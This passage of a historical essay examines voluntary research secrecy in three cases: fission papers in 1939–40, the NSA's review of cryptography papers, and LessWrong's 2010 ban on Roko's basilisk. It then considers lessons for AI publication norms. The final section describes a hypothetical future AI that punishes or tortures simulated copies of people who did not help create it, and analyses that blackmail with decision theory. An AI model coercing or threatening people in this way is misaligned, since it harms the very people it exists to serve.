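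The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait.

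When news of the French paper reached New York, Fermi argued that there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Joliot-Curie would agree to withhold results if the Americans persisted, since they could read French results without sharing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date established who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan could work but went along with it. A group in Washington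 agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined too.

### Joliot-Curie's refusal

The French team discussed the cable at length. Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues thought that nuclear power would come sooner than a bomb, and they needed to be first with their results to raise money for it. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Like Fermi and Bohr, they doubted that privately circulated manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

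A journalist's mistake made things worse. The Washington group had seen a few delayed neutrons from the radioactive fragments, which do not sustain a chain reaction by themselves. An American news agency reported that the group had seen neutrons from uranium, and later said the French result confirmed that work. The French cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the difference between the two results, and Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

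On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the published figure made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord (2022) adds in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and set up a secret project immediately afterwards.

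This was partly a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one dissenter undoes everybody else's restraint, but the organizers also made refusal easy. They let nearly two months pass between the letter and the cable, and they never got the one man at Columbia whose name would have carried weight to sign anything.

Weart says that the effort "failed disastrously". That is fair judged by what Szilard wanted to prevent, but publication alerted Britain as well as Germany. In 1941 British scientists persuaded the Americans that a bomb was practicable, which Wellerstein regards as the real turning point in the American programme. Nobody knows how long silence would have delayed Germany. Ord notes that once they knew of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, though thinking of it was much easier than measuring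 *ν*.

### The committee under Gregory Breit

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish much as before. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a nuclear reactor was probably feasible, and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort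 was under way when it had hardly begun, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, replaced these private appeals with a procedure. He proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June.

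An editor who was unsure whether to publish a paper on fission sent it to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of his subcommittee, Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. They advised on whether to publish, and Breit told the editor the outcome. They cleared harmless papers for publication, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers, who could still use and criticize the results.

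Breit knew he was asking authors to give up something valuable. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgment of the author's public spirit. Szilard had suggested going further and paying young physicists extra, since those without a reputation lose the most by staying silent. The promise of credit held in at least one important case. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues' paper on the discovery of plutonium, dated 28 January 1941, appeared in 1946.

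The arrangement had no legal force, and the Smyth Report calls it purely voluntary. But it was less separate from government than Weart suggests when he describes it as the work of physicists "with no government participation". Briggs already chaired the government's uranium committee, and when President Roosevelt had it reconstituted in June 1940, its members included Breit, Beams, Pegram and Urey. Five of the six people who decided which fission papers to withhold were therefore also overseeing the government's fission research. They could judge the physics as well as anyone, but nobody outside the project was in a position to tell them they were withholding too much.

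### The graphite question

The best-known claim that this secrecy worked concerns graphite. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen and was very scarce. The choice depended on how readily carbon captures neutrons, a tendency that physicists express as an area in millibarns.

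In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon captures very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. Then Pegram, a senior physicist whose judgment the Columbia group respected, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep it secret, which he did. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher value, and Germany went on with heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

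Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the measurements with modern data and translated the German reports. They give the following figures for carbon, after each experimenter had tried to allow for impurities.

| Source of the value | Neutron capture by carbon, millibarns |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
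| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940, withheld | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Repeat of Fermi's measurement, Chicago, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if the value was below 7.8, so Bothe's result was close to the limit. His graphite, from Siemens, contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. He tried to correct for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the missing boron.

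The Germans discovered the problem without Fermi's paper. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but concluded that nobody could in practice make purer carbon. Park and colleagues think this was right for wartime Germany. Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, in January 1940, and the steel industry needed all the coke it could get. A method for flushing boron out of graphite came only in 1947.

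Even the Americans only just managed it. They found an unusually clean coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, and in May 1942 a test pile built with graphite made from it reached a *k* of 0.995. Fermi used still purer graphite to get a self-sustaining reaction that December.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, agree with Park and colleagues that heavy water was the correct choice for Germany. Their view is not fully independent, since Reed had commented on a draft by Park and colleagues. Popp and colleagues also date the choice to May 1940 but attribute it to Bothe's experiment of January 1941, which can't be right. Ord still gives the older account, in which a bad measurement led Germany to reject graphite. But he also reports that Soviet physicists worked out the essential fact, how good a moderator graphite was, and published it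 in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without anyone abroad noticing.

Publishing Fermi's value of 3.0, which matched Heisenberg's own prediction, might still have mattered, because it would have given the Germans a reason to distrust Bothe's result and look for cleaner carbon sooner. But they would still have lacked the coke needed to make it. Withholding the figure was sensible given what Pegram knew, but the claim that it kept Germany from building a reactor now looks weak.

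The secrecy also affected America's allies. The British, following French scientists who had escaped to England, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice until the Americans corrected them. The withheld figure was also unreliable. Park and colleagues think Fermi came so close to the modern value because errors in his method happened to cancel the effect of impurities.

### Element 93 and the thinning journals

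Turner's withheld paper contained a more dangerous idea than he realized. When common uranium, element 92, absorbs a neutron, it turns into element 93 and then into element 94, later named plutonium. Turner predicted that element 94 would undergo fission. Because element 94 is chemically different from uranium, a bomb maker can separate the two far more easily than he can separate the rare fissile form of uranium from the common one.

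On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley announcing that they had made element 93. They had not seen the connection with fission research, so asking authors to flag their own dangerous papers would have missed this one. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support for his committee.

Historians disagree about how much damage the letter did. Ord says that the nations who could have benefited seem not to have noticed it at the time, and that Soviet scientists found it useful only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium. Popp and colleagues say that German scientists learned from it in June 1940 that element 93 decays into a long-lived element 94. This corrected Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had been considering element 93 as a bomb material. Ord's own chronology dates Germany's plutonium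 idea to July 1940, a month after the letter appeared, which fits their account better than his. Either way, the Germans could do little with the idea because they had no working cyclotron, the machine that Seaborg's team used to make the first samples, and never built a reactor that could produce plutonium in quantity.

The physicists' silence also revealed that they had something to hide. According to Ord, Soviet scientists realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. TIME magazine also reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

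### What the secrecy achieved

Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence about whether secrecy worked. Wellerstein made this point in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post on his blog Restricted Data, writing that German knowledge of the Allied work may have been limited, or that people there may have had the information and not believed it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of Szilard by Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI, which later kept its own research private by default, noted that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

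The Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which did not go through Breit's committee, is a better candidate for a secret that mattered. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a fairly small mass of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare fissile form, would explode if fast neutrons drove the reaction. They sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing. Popp and colleagues argue that German physicists never produced an equivalent, and that without one their government had no basis for deciding to build a bomb. Publication would have provided that basis. It is doubtful that Germany could have acted on it, since Popp and colleagues also think a uranium bomb was beyond its means and a plutonium bomb very unlikely.

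Secrecy also delayed the Allies. In 1941 the British sent the United States a report explaining that a bomb was feasible, but Briggs filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to cross the Atlantic to find out what had happened. One official could not have held up the result if it had been published openly.

The arrangement soon stopped being voluntary. According to Grace's interview with Wellerstein, individuals first censored themselves, then journals did so as a community, then civilian government agencies took over, and by 1943 the army was in charge. The physicists who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's book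 *Restricted Data*, describes the strict compartmentalization that followed, in which even people working on the bomb knew only their own part. Szilard and Teller both later argued that open publication had advantages.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Szilard could name most of the people he needed to persuade, and one editor handled nearly all the important American physics papers. In AI, far more people can do the relevant work, many of them at companies, and an author can post a paper online without asking any editor. A research group can still control whether it publishes its own results, but it has much less reason to think that this will control what the rest of the field publishes.

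The physicists also knew whom they were hiding their work from, so they could keep sharing it with everyone else. As France was falling in 1940, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Ord warns against treating the bomb's history as a guide to AI, partly because the world is not on the brink of total war and the new technologies are not weapons. An AI safety group that fears any company building more powerful systems has to treat most of its own profession as the enemy, and so loses the criticism that Szilard's scheme tried to preserve by sending manuscripts to cooperating laboratories.

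The physicists were withholding the number of neutrons released per fission. A second laboratory could measure it, and theory predicted roughly what would follow if it was high. Some AI results are similar, such as a training method that makes a model measurably more capable. A general idea about how intelligence works is different, and a group that withholds one is asking for far more trust than Fermi did.

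Breit's procedure is easier to copy than the conditions that made it work. The procedure included reviewers from several institutions, a record of when each author submitted, and a promise of eventual publication. A small AI group could send its withheld papers to a few researchers at other organizations on the same terms, even in peacetime.

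## Cryptography, 1975–1989: voluntary review of papers by the NSA

In wartime, the physicists on Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers sought voluntary cooperation from other physicists. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sought similar cooperation in peacetime from academics who mostly distrusted it. The NSA eventually got it, and the arrangement lasted about a decade.

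### Public keys and the NSA's fears

In older ciphers, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, so they must meet or send a courier before they can write to each other in private. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compared it to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting messages in but keeps secret the one for taking them out.

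Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in 1976, with a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret while somebody listens. They openly choose a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One of them picks a secret number *a* and announces the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The other picks *b* and does the same with *g*^*b*. Each then raises the number he received to his own secret power, and both arrive at

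*g*^(*ab*) mod *p*.

If *p* is 23, *g* is 5, *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, they announce 4 and 10, and both get 18. An eavesdropper has to work back from the announced numbers to *a* or *b*. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer when *p* has many hundreds of digits and the strangers choose it well.

The House committee described two NSA fears about open cryptographic research. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak, or adopt better ones, which would leave the NSA able to read less of their traffic. Researchers might also discover principles that American codes relied on. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explained that a leak would matter for a long time because some equipment then in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing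 codes to last until 2030. But he also gave a security reason for openness. American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications that foreign agents could sabotage, and good encryption would protect them.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman would present more. Meyer warned that publishing on encryption might break arms export law. He gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

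Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, the lawyer added that if a court found Hellman guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman had tried earlier to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which topics to avoid. A list of sensitive topics would have been an attention hazard, but without one even researchers willing to cooperate couldn't know what to avoid.

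At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on the stage. The lawyer had advised that a tenured professor could better survive a long court case, but nobody prosecuted any of the three.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. In April 1978 the Patent Office, acting for the NSA, forbade him to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. After protests in the press, the government withdrew the order in June.

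Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become NSA director the previous summer, called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without noticing that the material was already in the open literature, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging them. He arranged for senior staff to review such requests in future.

The reviewers disagreed about a cheap voice scrambler designed by inventors in Seattle, so Inman asked for a secrecy order, saying that in cases of uncertainty the agency should "err on the side of national security". In effect this gave the most worried reviewer a veto, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The government lifted that order too, in October 1978.

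### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had few legal powers to fall back on. The government could impose secrecy orders only on people who applied for patents, and export rules dealt mainly with equipment and closely related data. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised that using the export rules to restrain the publication of private researchers' cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional, though Inman disagreed. According to the NSA's internal history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, he tried to get a law like the one that lets the government classify anyone's work on nuclear weapons, but the bill was "dead on arrival".

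In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a dialogue with academics. The American Council on Education responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, along with university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

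At the group's second meeting, in May 1980, its cochairman relayed a suggestion from the NSA's lawyer that the members provisionally accept that open cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. They would have to take this on faith, because security rules prevented him from showing them why. The members voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, without deciding whether it was desirable.

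The charge of insularity applies here to a government agency. The people who wanted others to keep quiet said their reasons were secret too. The House committee noted that the members were considering restraint because of "unnameable threats" and had not received the Justice Department's opinion by mid-September. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

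Inman told Congress that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the United States to lose vital information, and suggested that other members ask the committee for its conclusions without the details. This was better than asking them to take his claim on faith. The committee's members weren't cryptologists, but they had clearances and didn't work for him, so they could have told him he was wrong.

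The study group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had been unable to assess the need for secrecy. Its final *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, which Denning (1981) published in a computing journal, proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who objected could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result.

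Every member accepted this except Davida. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from directly applicable knowledge. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to support controls. The system stayed formally voluntary, but it is unclear how free researchers felt to refuse.

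### What the reviewers caught and missed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and thought that two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction, though he does not describe any changes to the papers. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received. That leaves about 7% not approved, compared with about 4% flagged by 1982, but the two figures may not count the same thing. Either way, review stopped few papers. Many authors probably took part, since the NSA handled about 46 papers from a field that published fewer than 100 a year.

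The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially as journals were considering manuscripts while the agency reviewed them. It had already missed one when it approved a grant proposal by Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He later used the money to develop RSA, a public-key system named after him and his colleagues Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. The agency complains in its history that the proposal was so general that nobody spotted the threat. Like the physicists who published on element 93 in 1940, the reviewers were looking for dangers they already understood. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

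Reviewing grant proposals also gave the NSA influence over research before there was anything to publish. When its officials asked to see proposals in 1977, Fred Weingarten of the NSF agreed but refused to accept what he called secret reviews, "of the form 'Don't support this but I can't tell you why.'" Refusing such reviews is a good rule for any funder whose advisers cite dangers without explaining them.

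In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his results. The NSF awarded him the grant that December, on condition that he delay publishing any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. MIT objected that this condition was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. This let the agency raise objections without being the only reviewer.

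### Merkle's paper

By 1989 Merkle was at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru that condenses a file into a short fingerprint so that a user can detect tampering. Most encryption then needed special hardware to run at a useful speed, but Merkle's designs ran quickly on ordinary computers and so could have made encryption much cheaper.

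Xerox submitted Merkle's paper to the government while seeking an export licence for a program. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it. Merkle had given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them, worried about the restriction, passed the paper to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco.

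Gilmore sent Merkle's paper to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. In his post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote that the NSA had threatened to take its business away from a division of Xerox. A Xerox vice president denied this and said the company's decision was a business one, unrelated to NSA pressure. Gilmore thought Merkle wanted the work released, but Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

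One reader with a copy was enough to undo everyone else's restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. That does not settle whether Gilmore's decision did harm. The NSA never publicly explained why it considered the paper dangerous, so nobody outside the agency could weigh its reasons against his. Its objection also led to coverage in the *New York Times*, which is rare for a paper on encryption functions.

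The dispute also shows that nominally voluntary review can leave a researcher little choice. Merkle had no legal duty to obey the NSA, but his employer did business with the agency and controlled whether he could publish. An AI safety researcher whose funder also advises him on what to withhold is in a similar position, even if nobody threatens him.

### The British discovery

The NSA's critics did not yet know that British government cryptographers had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. The British government kept their work secret until 1997.

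As far as anybody knows, nothing leaked to the academics, who made the same discoveries on their own within two to six years. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the ideas from public researchers were new, and that the government or its collaborators had usually examined them years before. He meant to reassure Congress about the government's lead, but if he was right, rediscovery was routine and secrecy could protect such ideas only for a limited time.

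The British also overlooked two uses of their discovery, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*: solving the problem of distributing keys, and creating digital signatures, which let anyone verify who sent a message. Military users had little need for either, whereas a bank that deals with strangers needs both. A closed group knows its own problems best, so it can easily undervalue what it is hiding, and nobody outside can correct it.

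Open research also did less harm than the NSA had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had taken up the new methods much more slowly than he had predicted, and that the consequences for national security were less dramatic. He said that in hindsight he would have been interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. His testimony is more persuasive because he was admitting that he had been wrong.

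Hellman recalled that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego and told himself to forget about what was right, because he would never have a bigger impact on society. He still thinks he would have done most of it again, but he did not claim that the outcome vindicated his judgment. A later film about the Manhattan Project alarmed him because the project's scientists, like him, had decided what they wanted to do before finding reasons for it. A researcher who stands to become famous by publishing is no more neutral than an agency that wants to keep intercepting other people's messages.

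### The secret inside DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) allows a more direct comparison between public and secret design. IBM designed it, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data. It used a 56-bit key and scrambled messages using tables called S-boxes. The key length and the tables were public, but IBM and the NSA kept their reasons for choosing those tables secret.

Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened DES. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* cleared the agency of tampering with the design, but found that it had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. Inman publicly called the charge of weakening DES "totally false" in 1979. Corrigan-Gibbs reports, citing declassified documents, that the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits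 to 48, and that the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys that an attacker must try, so the compromise made the search 256 times shorter, and a 48-bit key would have made it 65,536 times shorter.

The secret part of the DES design turned out to be good. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. It worked against several other ciphers, including weaker versions of Merkle's Khafre and Snefru, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that they had known about the attack in 1974 and chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful technique.

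This is the episode's best evidence in favor of secrecy. Secrecy kept a useful method of attack out of the open literature for about sixteen years, and DES users had a stronger cipher in the meantime. But the users could not tell a careful design from a hidden trap, and many outsiders wrongly suspected the part of the design they couldn't examine. Merkle, in the paper that Gilmore circulated, saw no particular reason to suspect a trap, but thought it would be better to publish the criteria and settle the doubts. He and other critics were able to examine the key length, and they were right that 56 bits was too short.

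Merkle argued that the basic principles of DES should be kept because nobody had publicly broken it, and this became the field's standard test of a cipher. A cipher earns trust when many capable people who would enjoy breaking it have tried and failed. A designer's private assurance is much weaker evidence, even when it turns out to be correct, as it did with the S-boxes.

### Limiting experiments instead of papers

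Biologists had recently responded to a possible danger by limiting laboratory work while leaving scientists free to publish. Participants in the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA matched the strictness of containment to an experiment's estimated risk and agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned this approach into research rules in 1976. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compares those rules with the NSA's review of papers and treats both as moments when a science lost its freedom from government control.

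The biologists' restrictions were much easier to check. They feared that a modified organism might escape, so an inspector could look at the laboratory, and publishing the results helped everyone learn whether the precautions were excessive. In cryptography, the NSA worried about the theorem itself, so there was nothing physical to contain. Asilomar is therefore a poor model for AI research when the danger is that others will read how to build a system, though it is a better one when the danger comes from running the system.

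### When openness protects people

Openness makes a cipher safer because a good cipher's security depends on the key, which users can change, rather than on keeping the method secret. Attackers will study the method anyway. If a friendly researcher finds a flaw first, users can repair the cipher or switch to another. The same reasoning supports letting outsiders attack the safeguards an AI company relies on, provided the company can fix the flaws they find.

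The argument for openness fails when readers can use the information to do harm and the potential victims can't do much with it. People can't replace their cells as they would a key, so publishing a pathogen's genome doesn't protect them the way publishing a cipher's flaw can. Openness can also help an adversary defend itself. If Americans learn that their cipher is weak, they can replace it, but so can a hostile government whose messages the NSA has been reading.

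Some findings, such as differential cryptanalysis, can help attackers break ciphers and also help designers build stronger ones. While IBM kept the technique secret, other people went on designing ciphers without it. IBM could have published the rules for good S-boxes and kept the attack secret, but a capable reader could have worked out the attack from the rules, much as Soviet physicists learned from what American journals had stopped publishing.

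## LessWrong's ban on Roko's basilisk, 2010–2015

In July 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post which argued that a future AI might punish anyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. He thought that ideas of this kind might harm the people who read them, whereas the fission physicists and the NSA had withheld results that they thought an enemy could use. He then banned the topic from the forum, which made it famous.

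### The thought experiment

The author, a forum user who went by Roko, was attacking Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned that such an AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as early as possible. To speed up its creation, it might commit itself to punishing those who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their spare income to reducing it.

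The AI would gain nothing by threatening people who had never thought of this, because they could not respond to the threat. Reading the post supposedly created the danger by making a response possible. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but thought it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Many later accounts wrongly present his post as an appeal for help in building the AI.

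### What the threat would need

The obvious problem is that the AI cannot change the past. By the time it exists, people have already given it whatever help they were going to give, so punishing them would waste resources. Roko tried to solve this with timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had invented as a better account of rational choice. LessWrong's page on the episode, *Roko's basilisk*, explains the theory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

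You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does, so under the standard theory, which counts only what your choice causes, you should defect. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. You will each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, so cooperating is better. Timeless decision theory takes account of this link between the two choices even though neither causes the other.

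Roko applied the same reasoning to agents who live at different times. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob, an AI that does not exist yet, will make decisions. If she predicts that Bob will punish her unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to pay now. Bob has a reason to be an agent who punishes, because otherwise Alice won't pay.

A little algebra shows where this breaks down. Let *B* be what the AI gains if a person helps and *C* the cost of punishing her if she doesn't. Say she helps with probability *p*₁ if the AI will really punish her and *p*₀ if it is bluffing. A serious threat is better for the AI than a bluff only if

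(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*B* > (1 − *p*₁)*C*.

Alice can read Bob's code, so for her the two probabilities differ. A real person can't inspect an AI that nobody has designed, and so can't tell a serious threat from a bluff. That makes *p*₁ equal to *p*₀ and the left side zero, so the AI does at least as well by bluffing. Yudkowsky made this objection without the algebra on Reddit in 2014, and added that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make himself a victim even if he tried.

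Someone who did know enough could still refuse to give in. If her policy is to ignore all blackmail, both probabilities are zero and carrying out the threat only leaves the blackmailer worse off. In a comment on a different problem, Yudkowsky showed how a less rigid policy can also defeat extortion. Two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one of them demands $6 where $5 would be fair. The other agrees slightly less than five times in six, so demanding $6 yields slightly less than $5 on average, which is no better than asking for the fair share. LessWrong's page acknowledges that nobody has formally proved that agents who use these decision theories can resist blackmail.

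The argument also works only if the reader cares about a punishment that might come after her death, since in the usual telling the AI tortures a copy of her. And she has to worry about this particular AI, when she could as easily imagine one that rewards its helpers and leaves everybody else alone, or one that punishes people for giving in to threats. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case hell exists. The wager faces the same objection, since people can imagine rival gods.

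The basilisk illustrates a limit of the decision-theory result that Jessica Taylor used against claims of infohazards. An ideally rational agent acting alone cannot expect to do worse by learning a fact, but she may do worse if somebody else will treat her differently because she knows it. A witness who learns a gangster's name is in this position, and Roko mistakenly supposed that a reader in 2010 was too.

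According to LessWrong's page, most users rejected the argument at the time. This is the forum's account of itself, but the reasons it gives for rejecting the argument are good, and the forum's critics rarely defend the argument either.

### The deletion and the explanation

Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) was worried enough to have "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this in a furious reply, much of it in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving "distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail". He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmail knew enough to make it work. He then deleted the post and its comments and forbade further discussion.

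Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never believed Roko's scenario, since an AI acting on humanity's considered values would not torture people. He was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. Yudkowsky also feared that some unknown variant might work. He thought no variant could benefit anybody, so he had no reason to leave the post up.

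This mostly matches what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. But in his original reply he also wrote that "you have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and complained that people clever enough to do that could not keep quiet. Anyone reading those lines would assume he thought Roko had come up with one. Yudkowsky blames himself for not adding disclaimers. He probably did reject Roko's version, but took blackmail by future AIs seriously enough to think that careless people might bring it on themselves.

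Even in 2014, Yudkowsky explained himself reluctantly. He said there were further obstacles to the basilisk, but he would not describe them in case somebody found a way around them.

### How the ban spread the idea

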